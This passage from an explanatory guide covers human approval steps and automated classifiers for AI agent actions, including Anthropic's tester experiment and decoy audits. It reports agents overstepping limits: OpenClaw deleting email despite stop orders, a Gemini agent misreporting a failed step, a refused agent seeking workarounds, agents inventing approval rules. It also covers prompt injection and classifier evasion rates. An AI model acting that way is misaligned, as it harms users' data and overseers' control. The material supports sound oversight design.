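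The policy would also produce many more approval requests. Among harmless tools that the scanner had flagged, the share needing approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A reviewer facing that many unnecessary requests might well approve a dangerous one too.

An application can safely act on a "destructive" label whoever wrote it, because a false one only causes an unnecessary prompt. Believing a false "read-only" label removes the only check, so a deployer should accept that label only from a supplier it has reason to trust, or after testing the tool. According to the protocol's maintainers, most applications instead treat the user's decision to install a tool server as sufficient reason to trust that server.

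### Where the defaults are hard to apply

If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a mistaken deletion can be reversed only if someone notices it within that time. Staff would notice within minutes if today's car bookings vanished. But if they open a set of contracts only once every 90 days, and the agent wrongly deletes it at a random moment, there is a two-in-three chance that nobody will look for it within 30 days and the loss will be permanent. The deployer could allow and log deletions of the bookings but hold deletions of the contracts for a person's approval. It should also check that the recovery period applies to the command the agent uses, and forbid the agent from emptying the recycle bin.

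The same email can fall into different rows depending on what the agent does with it. Saving a draft is a write, which the business can allow. Sending the draft contacts a third party and may commit the business to something, so the default is to hold it for approval. If the mail system automatically sends everything in a folder at 9 a.m., saving a draft in that folder counts as sending it. The option to cancel a message within 30 seconds changes little when an agent sends it and nobody is watching.

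Overwriting can be deletion under another name. This command contains no DELETE, and a database account without the DELETE privilege could run it if it had permission to update the table:

```sql
UPDATE accounts SET email = '';
```

An agent can destroy data without deleting a record, for example by blanking every customer's email address. Edits should therefore be classified by whether the deployer can easily retrieve the old content. Editing a document that keeps its earlier versions is an ordinary write. Replacing the only copy is a destructive operation, meaning one that removes or overwrites something and can't easily be undone, and the agent should need approval for it just as it would for a deletion.

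Reading is harmless only if the data stays where it is. Suppose an agent reads a customer list to prepare a report, then opens a web address that includes some of the customers' names. Both calls may be labeled read-only, but the second gives the names to whoever runs the website. An attacker can cause this by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration that hid them in a calendar event's description. They also cite the developer Simon Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing data even if each tool seems safe alone.

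The rule therefore has to take into account what the agent has already done in the session, not just the current call. Once an agent has read private data, the software could hold anything the agent tries to send outside until a person approves it. But almost every useful business task involves some private data, so this would produce constant approval requests. It is more practical to hold only messages and web requests to destinations that the deployer hasn't approved in advance, though the agent can still send the wrong customer's data to an approved destination.

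Small payments cause a similar problem. Suppose a business lets its agent refund up to $100 without approval. The agent misreads the returns policy and pays 1,000 customers $50 each. Every refund is within the limit, but the business loses $50,000. One misunderstanding caused all of these errors, so the calculation should use the whole $50,000 loss. The earlier calculation, in which no single $50 refund was worth a $2 review, treated errors as separate.

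The remedy is a cumulative limit. If the agent also needs approval once its refunds for the day reach $1,000, it can pay 20 customers, and the 21st refund waits for a person. A daily limit alone would still let the agent lose the full $50,000 over 50 days if nobody checked, so the business also needs a longer-term limit or a regular review. The limit should apply to the account the money comes from, because ten copies of the agent with a $1,000 limit each could refund $10,000 a day. Databases also need cumulative limits, because an agent can get around a 1,000-row threshold by deleting 900 rows at a time.

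Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that handles sensitive data, uses such a limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the combined bank transfer at total base salaries plus a margin, and hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything beyond the authorised terms. Payroll suits this method because the right total is easy to predict. Refunds are less regular, and a product recall might require 1,000 of them in a day. A manager could then approve the whole batch once, after checking the reason, the list of customers and the $50,000 total.

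## Building the approval step

Once a deployer has decided which actions to hold for approval, it needs software that can stop them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products could pause and ask a person before acting. The products differ in what they show that person and in how long an approval lasts.

### From proposal to execution

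In the invented clean-up case, an employee asks an agent to "clean up old test accounts" and the agent proposes a command that would delete 214 rows. A working approval step handles the command like this:

1. **Proposal.** The model returns the command. Nothing has run yet.
2. **Classification.** Software outside the model applies the deployer's rules and allows, refuses or holds the command.
3. **Hold.** The software stores the exact command. The agent doesn't have the credential needed to run it.
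4. **Review.** A named person, such as the head of IT, sees the request.
5. **Record.** The software saves the decision and who made it.
6. **Execution.** The software runs the stored command once and sends the agent the result.

How an action should be classified often depends on what the agent did earlier. In Microsoft's example, a credential for the workplace chat service Slack is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open design for these checks, therefore lets rules depend on the session's history as well as the tool and its inputs. Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans such a program for sensitive tools before running it and pauses if it finds one.

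The last two steps are easy to get wrong. In August, the developers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, found that their software could fail to save a record of who had approved a destructive call, log a warning, and run the call anyway. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) records their decision to run the call only if that record has been saved. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten software systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could test this, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved.

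### Why "ask me first" is not enough

An agent can lose an approval rule that exists only in its instructions, such as "ask me before deleting anything". In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her account, quoted by Willison, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. The summary left out her instruction. The agent began clearing old email and kept going after she had told it several times to stop.

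AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes this as an attempted deletion. The explanation is Yue's own. Better wording might not have helped, because she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, according to her reply on X quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Summaries can also add rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small models with a prompt that included the sentence "Some actions need approval." The agents guessed which actions it meant, and some wrote those guesses into their summaries as restrictions. The researchers replaced the sentence with one limiting approval to actions that the rules or the user had named. Requests about actions that needed no approval fell from 278 to 112.

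An instruction in a prompt is only part of the text the model reads, which also includes documents and web pages that an attacker may have written. Wang and colleagues say that relying on prompt instructions is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

Rules enforced outside the model don't depend on the model remembering or correctly interpreting an instruction. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions only affect what the model tries to do. A tool can also enforce a rule itself. For example, the file-deletion command in Railway's command-line program won't run when an AI agent calls it.

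Limits on the agent's credential are usually stronger still, because they apply however the agent words its command. Anthropic warns that a rule matching a command's text isn't a security boundary around the program named in that text. *genai_genie:delete*, a documentation page from the cloud host DigitalOcean, shows that the right to delete can instead be kept separate from the right to view, so a token with only the right to view can't delete anything.

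Prompts are still useful for judgements that are hard to turn into rules. Telling the agent to ask when a word like "old" is unclear may keep it from proposing a bad command, but the deployer shouldn't count on that instruction to stop one.

### What the approver should see

Here is a bad request for the clean-up command:

> The agent wants to run a database command to finish cleaning up old test accounts. Allow?
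>
> Yes / Always allow / No

Here is a good request for the same deletion:

> **Permanently delete 214 accounts from the LIVE customer database?**
>
> - **Target:** the accounts table in "main", which customers are using now
> - **Selection:** marked as test, last login before 5 December 2025
> - **Warning:** 11 of the 214 accounts have a paid subscription
> - **Undo:** only from last night's backup; about three hours' work
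> - **Requested by:** Maya Lim, customer support: "clean up old test accounts"
> - **Agent's reason (not checked):** "These test accounts are no longer in use"
> - **Safer alternative:** deactivate the accounts for 30 days, then delete any that nobody has missed
>
> Deactivate instead / Delete all 214 / Refuse
>
> *If nobody answers by 11:30, the system will refuse this request.*

The bad request repeats the agent's mistake, because it calls the accounts "test accounts". An approver who trusts that description has no reason to refuse. The good request puts the agent's reason on a separate line and takes the other facts from the command and the database. The software can get the two counts by running a harmless query with the same conditions:

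```sql
SELECT count(*) AS total,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE plan = 'paid') AS paying
FROM accounts
WHERE is_test = true AND last_login < '2025-12-05';
```

Someone has to prepare for this by marking "main" as live and telling the software that paying customers matter and which column identifies them. A deployer can't prepare for every possible command, but it can do this for the few tables it would least like to lose.

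Many products show much less. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's custom actions and the agent Manus gave almost no context by default when asking for approval. Claude Code shows the command, which helps a programmer more than an office manager. The most detailed displays, such as a marked-up comparison of old and new text, were mostly for file edits and plans.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score. The score can mislead, since an agent that has misunderstood "test" may still be very confident. IMDA also suggests making approvers write a justification for high-risk actions. This takes time, but an approver who had to explain why 11 paying customers should lose their accounts would probably notice the problem.

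### How CodeBuddy explains a command

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation when it asks to run a complex command. In the example Tencent gave IMDA, the agent proposes a dense line of code that backs up a database. It explains where the command will save a compressed copy, that the command will ask for the database's main password, and that the original will not change.

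This is much easier to judge than the code alone. But the explanation calls the backup "a read-only operation", although the command writes a complete copy of the database to disk. If the database holds customers' details, the approver should consider who can open that copy. The explanation is in the first person, which suggests that the agent wrote it, so it could repeat the agent's misunderstanding. An approver needs to see the exact command and independently checked facts alongside the explanation. The case study includes no figures on whether the explanations improve engineers' decisions.

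According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and CodeBuddy refuses an action that needs approval if it can't show the request. CodeBuddy's *Security* adds that a command matching no rule needs approval. These are good defaults, because an action nobody wrote a rule for leads to a question or a refusal instead of running unreviewed.

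The "don't ask again" option is riskier. CodeBuddy saves the stable opening part of the command, so a person who has seen one command may also approve others that begin the same way. Claude Code also saves broader rules, but it names the rule in the option and offers it only when the request can show everything the rule would allow.

### Choices with costs on both sides

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving each action might take dozens. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login system can trigger an approval request for every file edit and command. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. At PocketOS, a plan to "fix the login mismatch in staging" would have looked harmless. A sensible compromise is to approve the plan for routine steps and still hold each destructive call for separate approval. The coding agent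 Devin has two checkpoints, one for the plan and another for the finished code.

A second approver can catch errors the first missed, and makes it harder for one dishonest employee to authorise a theft. If each independently catches half of all errors, together they catch three-quarters. If the second just trusts the first, they still catch only half, at twice the cost. In the previous section's example, one $2 review was worthwhile for payments above $4,000. A second review would catch only another quarter of the errors, so it is worthwhile above $8,000, and only if it is independent. It helps to give the two approvers different questions. One could check that the accounts are unwanted, and the other that the backup works.

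Binding an approval to exact inputs stops anyone from using it for a different action. Payment law already requires this in some cases. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. However, the agent then needs a new approval even to correct a spelling mistake. For low-risk work, the approver could approve a range of inputs, such as invoices from one supplier up to $500.

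Approving the exact wording of a command isn't always enough, because the same deletion command can remove different rows an hour later if someone has changed the data. The software should therefore save the 214 account numbers and delete only those accounts, after checking that none now belongs to a paying customer.

That risk is also a reason for approvals to expire. A short time limit may not give the approver enough time to investigate, but with a long one, the facts in the request may be out of date by the time they decide. Deployers can set separate limits for answering the request and for using the approval. For example, an approver might have two hours to decide about the accounts, and the command would then have to run within five minutes of approval.

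If nobody answers, refusal is the safer default for a deletion or payment. The agent framework gradion-ai can reject a request that goes unanswered for a set time. Such requests should also be rejected if the approval software fails. Refusing by default delays legitimate work, including urgent work such as stopping an intruder. A refused agent may also look for another way to reach its goal, as the agent in IMDA's example did when the head of engineering was off work. Claude Code normally stops the agent's turn when the user refuses without comment. If the user adds a reason, the agent receives it and continues, which is more convenient but less suitable after a refused deletion.

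Emergencies justify some exceptions, but the agent shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency. In the Singapore group's invented case, the agent broke into a server without asking because Alice was asleep and a fitness class might fill up. A deployer can approve a few reversible protective actions in advance, such as locking an account after a suspected theft. For anything else, an on-call manager could grant temporary access that expires within the hour, and a colleague could review its use the next day. Without that review, staff may start to call ordinary work urgent to save time.

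### Needing fewer approvals

Approval is only one safeguard, and several others work even when the approver makes a mistake. In the clean-up case, they would have had these effects:

| Measure | Effect on the clean-up | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can list accounts but not delete them | Someone else has to do any real deletions |
| Separate test and live credentials | The agent can delete accounts only in a test copy | Mistakes in tasks that need live access |
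| Trial run | The software counts the 214 rows and finds the 11 paying customers | Harm that the trial doesn't measure |
| Delayed or recoverable deletion | Staff can restore the accounts for 30 days | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Spending limit | None, but it would cap mistaken refunds | Many small losses below the limit |
| Backup the agent can't reach | The firm can restore last night's accounts | Changes made since the backup, and the outage |

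Permissions should be limited in time as well as scope. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived and had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab describes a safer connection that Railway offers to agents. With it, a person chooses which projects the agent may use, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that are not stored on the user's computer.

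A sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, lets an agent work without constantly asking for approval. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Code made 84% fewer approval requests when it could run commands in a sandbox without asking. The deployer then relies on the sandbox being set up correctly, so the deployer should check that it contains no live credentials.

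A trial run can show the result of a change to a live system before anyone commits to it. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes for review and applies none of them until the user confirms. A system can also wait before making a deletion permanent. Railway added a 48-hour delay to its API after the PocketOS incident, and Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day recycle bin with separate permissions for deleting and restoring. Users can also empty that bin immediately, so a deployer should prevent the agent from doing so.

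A backup needs different protection from the data it copies, because an agent with a credential that can delete both could destroy both by mistake. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) promotes backups that nobody, including the account's administrator, can alter or delete. Snowflake sells this feature, but the reasoning is sound. A deployer that uses such backups may have to keep data it would rather erase, including data a customer has asked it to remove. The deployer should also practise restoring the backup, since the one behind the Swedish television series failed when the editors needed it.

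A person or separate software should do the restoring, because an agent that is wrong about what it did is likely to be wrong about how to undo it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini coding agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded, losing the user's files one by one as it "moved" them there. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.

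### Records that show who authorised what

After a loss, a log entry that reads "approved by admin" is nearly useless if six people share the admin account. For each held action, the deployer should be able to produce:

- the original request and the name of the person who made it;
- the exact call the agent proposed, with its inputs;
- the rule that held the call, and which version of the rule was in force;
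- the request as the approver saw it, including any warnings;
- the approver's name, decision and reason, and the time;
- the call that ran, the credential it used and the result.

Responsibility for a mistaken approval depends partly on what the approver saw. Someone who approved the bad request above never learned about the 11 paying customers, so the fault lies mostly with whoever designed the request, whereas someone who approved the good one saw the warning and went ahead. To keep a record of what the approver saw, Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, from a small open-source project, stores the stated reason, likely impact and undo procedure along with the decision.

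Actions that ran without an approval request need records too. If someone chose "don't ask again" in March and the agent deletes a folder under that rule in June, the June log should identify the rule and the person who created it. Logs should also identify anyone who widened the agent's permissions or switched off a safeguard, since contracts may make the deployer bear the resulting losses.

The agent must not be able to edit the approval records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs. The company that keeps the records could still change them, and it may be a party to a dispute over what was approved. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten systems they examined produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

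The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which is not an agreed standard, proposes that the approver sign the exact action with a digital key that the system's operator doesn't hold. A court or insurer could then check the signature without trusting the platform or the deployer. The signature would show which action the key's holder had approved, but not whether that person had read the request.

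## Checking whether human approvers catch dangerous actions

A deployer can measure how often the people who approve an agent's actions notice a dangerous request. Anthropic ran such a test on its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the result in August 2026, when it announced that the agent would by default stop asking many users to approve each action.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and not approving it counted as a catch.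 Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each command appeared.

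Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If a rejection by either had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

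A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier refused. The testers also had little to lose. A tester who assumed the environment contained nothing valuable had a fair reason to click "approve", whereas a finance manager who approves three payments a day from the company's account has good reason to check each one. Most of what the testers saw was terse coding commands, which are harder to judge than a payee and an amount.

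The company also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and used the experiment to justify a change that lets the agent work longer without stopping. It says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Modest biases could hardly account for a gap of 75 percentage points, so the 13.6% figure is still strong evidence against relying on frequent prompts to protect a coding environment. But it's a poor estimate of what a particular approver would catch elsewhere.

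Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so flagging more trivial events in auto mode would lower its percentage without making it safer.

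### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic's earlier engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gives the missing error rates for the version in use then. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reconsiders anything it flagged.

| Test set | Error measured | After the quick check | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
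| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reconsidering removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help, but it comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

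The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

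*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested that weakness with 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the targets or the level of risk vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the resulting actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because it didn't check edits to files inside the project, and agents often used such edits to get the same result as a command. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

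This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the tests used different actions. Some commands are dangerous in any context, while others are dangerous only because they affect more than the user intended. The invented request to "clean up old test accounts" is of the second kind, so a deployer shouldn't expect an 89% catch rate on it.

The results from April may also be out of date. Before August, Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo's attacks then got past it 7% of the time, down from 12%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

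### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March. An approval rate depends on how good the agent's requests are as well as on how carefully people read them, so a high rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, although it is often taken as proof. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused all the dangerous requests and no others would approve 99.9%. To separate the two effects, someone has to insert requests whose right answer is already known, as Anthropic's experiment did.

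Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a plan, though many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just want a different design. In an experiment with 48 people, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found that agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through a plan. However, people were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

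Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than their approval rate. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

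Turning prompts off isn't always negligent. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which summarises Anthropic's usage research, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes the same two trends. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they limited agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and checked the results. Counting clicks on "approve" misses nearly all of this oversight. But interrupting is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

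### Experiments by other researchers

Independent experiments have mostly found higher catch rates than Anthropic's, although people still approved many bad requests.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

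Volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% with a display that showed the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps and the pending one. With the display, they also refused more of the harmless requests, 14% instead of 8%, and took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. A plain log of the same facts in time order raised the catch rate to 68%, so most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance.

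Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. But going beyond the request isn't always harmful, and some of them may have welcomed the extra help. Of the participants in this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

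Much of the difference from Anthropic's result may come from how often bad requests appeared. They made up half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and more than a third in Yan's, but only one prompt in each session of Anthropic's. People who keep finding bad requests have a reason to keep checking for them. Real deployments are closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, since most of an agent's requests are harmless.

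Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, provide some evidence that people relax after an agent succeeds just once. They gave 36 programmers code from an agent, some of it with defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly since the failure. These numbers are small, and reviewing finished code is different from approving an action.

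The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw a similar problem when they redesigned the display of an agent's work. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A deployer therefore can't judge the effectiveness of a new approval screen by asking staff whether they like it.

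People do even worse when an attacker has taken control of the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

These results fit older research on automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The safety report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if correcting it took extra work. An approval screen with a one-click "approve" button and a "refuse" button that opens a form therefore encourages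 people to approve actions they should refuse.

### When the approver takes the blame

An approval record names one person, so if the action does harm, everyone else involved can easily blame that person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which someone absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

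This is a strong objection to approval steps. Someone who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is in that file, even though the prompt doesn't show it. In the invoice example, the reviewer can't tell from an ordinary prompt that the file contains forbidden data. It would be unfair to call that reviewer careless, and the approval step would give the business someone to blame without making it any safer.

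Defenders of approval can reply that the unfairness comes from bad approval steps and that a business can build better ones. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing enough of what it is doing, having real control over it, and having time to intervene. The primer adds that oversight shouldn't be a burden on individual users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly ties responsibility to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. In the clean-up case, an approver who saw the warning about paying customers, had time to investigate and still chose to delete would be responsible by that standard.

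The reply works only if someone checks that approvers are in that position. A deployer that has never tested its approvers doesn't know whether its approval step is a safeguard or a way of assigning blame. If its tests show that they catch one dangerous request in seven, it would struggle to blame the next person who misses one, because it knew that approvers miss most of them.

Anthropic's experiment may affect disputes in the same way. The company's terms leave customers to decide where human review is appropriate, and it has now published evidence that people who click through prompts miss most dangerous commands. A deployer could cite that evidence to argue that a click was never a meaningful review, but a third party could also cite it to fault the deployer for relying on prompts after the evidence was public.

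### A test with harmless decoys

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and monitoring of override rates and response times. Those figures are easier to interpret if the deployer also knows how many dangerous requests its approvers miss. It can find out with decoys, which are fake requests that imitate dangerous ones:

1. Write decoys based on the losses the business most fears, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The request must contain the fact that makes it wrong, because otherwise the test measures guessing.
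2. Make sure that approving a decoy runs nothing, contacts nobody and sends no result to the agent. Try this with invented data first.
3. Insert the decoys at random points, including late in long sessions. Leave plenty of genuine requests between them, since catching one may make people more alert for the next.
4. Have a second person judge a random sample of genuine requests without seeing the approver's decisions. This shows which refusals were wrong.
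5. Put the same decoys and genuine requests through any automated reviewer.

For the fourth step, the deployer needs a consistent way to tell good requests from bad. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) offers a simple one. For each task, the researchers list what the agent may change and count an action as authorised only if everything it explicitly targets is on the list. They then measure the share of unauthorised actions that the checker approves and the share of authorised actions that it blocks. The deployer can use the same two measures for human approvers.

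The deployer should break the results down by how far into the session each request came. In this invented example, three approvers each handle about 50 requests a day, including one decoy, for 30 working days. An override means the approver refused or changed what the agent proposed in a genuine request.

| Position in the session | Decoys caught | Good requests wrongly refused | Median response time | Overrides |
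|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 1–10 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 25 seconds | 9% |
| Requests 11–30 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 14 seconds | 6% |
| Requests 31 onwards | 9 of 30 (30%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 5 seconds | 2% |

The drop from 80% to 60% could be chance with so few decoys, but the drop to 30% almost certainly isn't. Response times also fell, so the approvers had probably stopped reading. The firm could send each person fewer requests or spread them over the day. If approvers had caught few decoys from the start, fatigue would be a less likely cause, and the firm should look at what information the requests show. If both catches and wrongful refusals had risen, approvers might be refusing more of everything.

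Overrides and response times are useful between tests because collecting them takes no extra work, but neither is reliable alone. Approvers may override the agent less often because it has improved. They may answer quickly because they know the supplier, or slowly because they were at lunch. The clearest warning sign is an answer that arrives sooner than anyone could have read the request. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

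A small test can make approvers look better or worse than they are. An approver who catches all 20 decoys in a test might still miss about one in seven over the long run. Decoys also test only whether people catch the kinds of errors that someone thought to imitate.

Staff should know that the business uses decoys, though not when. This will probably make them more careful, so the measured catch rate may not last if the decoys stop. The business should use the results to improve workloads and request screens, not to discipline approvers, since someone who fears being disciplined for missing a decoy can simply refuse every request. An approver who spots a real attack may also assume it is a drill. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious request, and the security team should treat each report as real until it has checked the list of decoys.

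### People, software or both

A deployer can have people review every action, have software review every action, or have software review every action and people also review the few most serious ones.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | They may know things the software can't see | Attention falls as requests accumulate | A handful of important requests a day |
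| Software reviews everything | It treats the hundredth request like the first | It can misread vague permission, and nobody else looks | Reversible work in a test copy |
| Software reviews everything, people also review the gravest few | The worst actions get two checks, with few interruptions | Both can miss the same error | Live databases, payments, messages to customers |

The combined arrangement is meant to save people's attention for the decisions where it is most useful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, the result illustrates the argument more than it proves it. The 64% isn't a target, because about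 two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

Yan's experiment suggests that filtering alone may not be enough. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant. It correctly passed on all seven actions that went beyond the request, but participants approved 46% of them. People who saw all 18 requests approved 40% of the seven, so cutting the number of prompts by nearly half did not make people noticeably stricter. However, ten prompts out of 18 is still a lot, and no participant was responsible for protecting a business's money or data.

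Combining a classifier with human approval is the best choice for most deployers whose agents can cause serious losses. Fixed rules should decide which actions a person sees, such as every deletion from a live database. If the classifier decides, a dangerous action it fails to recognise never reaches a person. The person should also decide before seeing the classifier's verdict, because a label such as "checked: safe" invites automation bias. The person and the classifier should have different information. In Anthropic's experiment, people added almost nothing to the classifier, but they were judging the same kind of command with no special knowledge of the system.

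Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A deployer that relies on Claude Code's prompts for this should check its settings, because recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An administrator can set a different mode for the whole organisation.

How many actions count as "the gravest few" depends on how many requests approvers can review before they start missing dangerous ones. If a firm's decoy test shows that approvers catch far fewer dangerous actions after the tenth request, the firm can limit each person to ten requests per session, starting with the actions that could do the most damage. Any further action needs another approver, a narrower permission for the agent, or a delay that lets someone undo it.

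## Estimating the risk that remains and deciding whether to accept it

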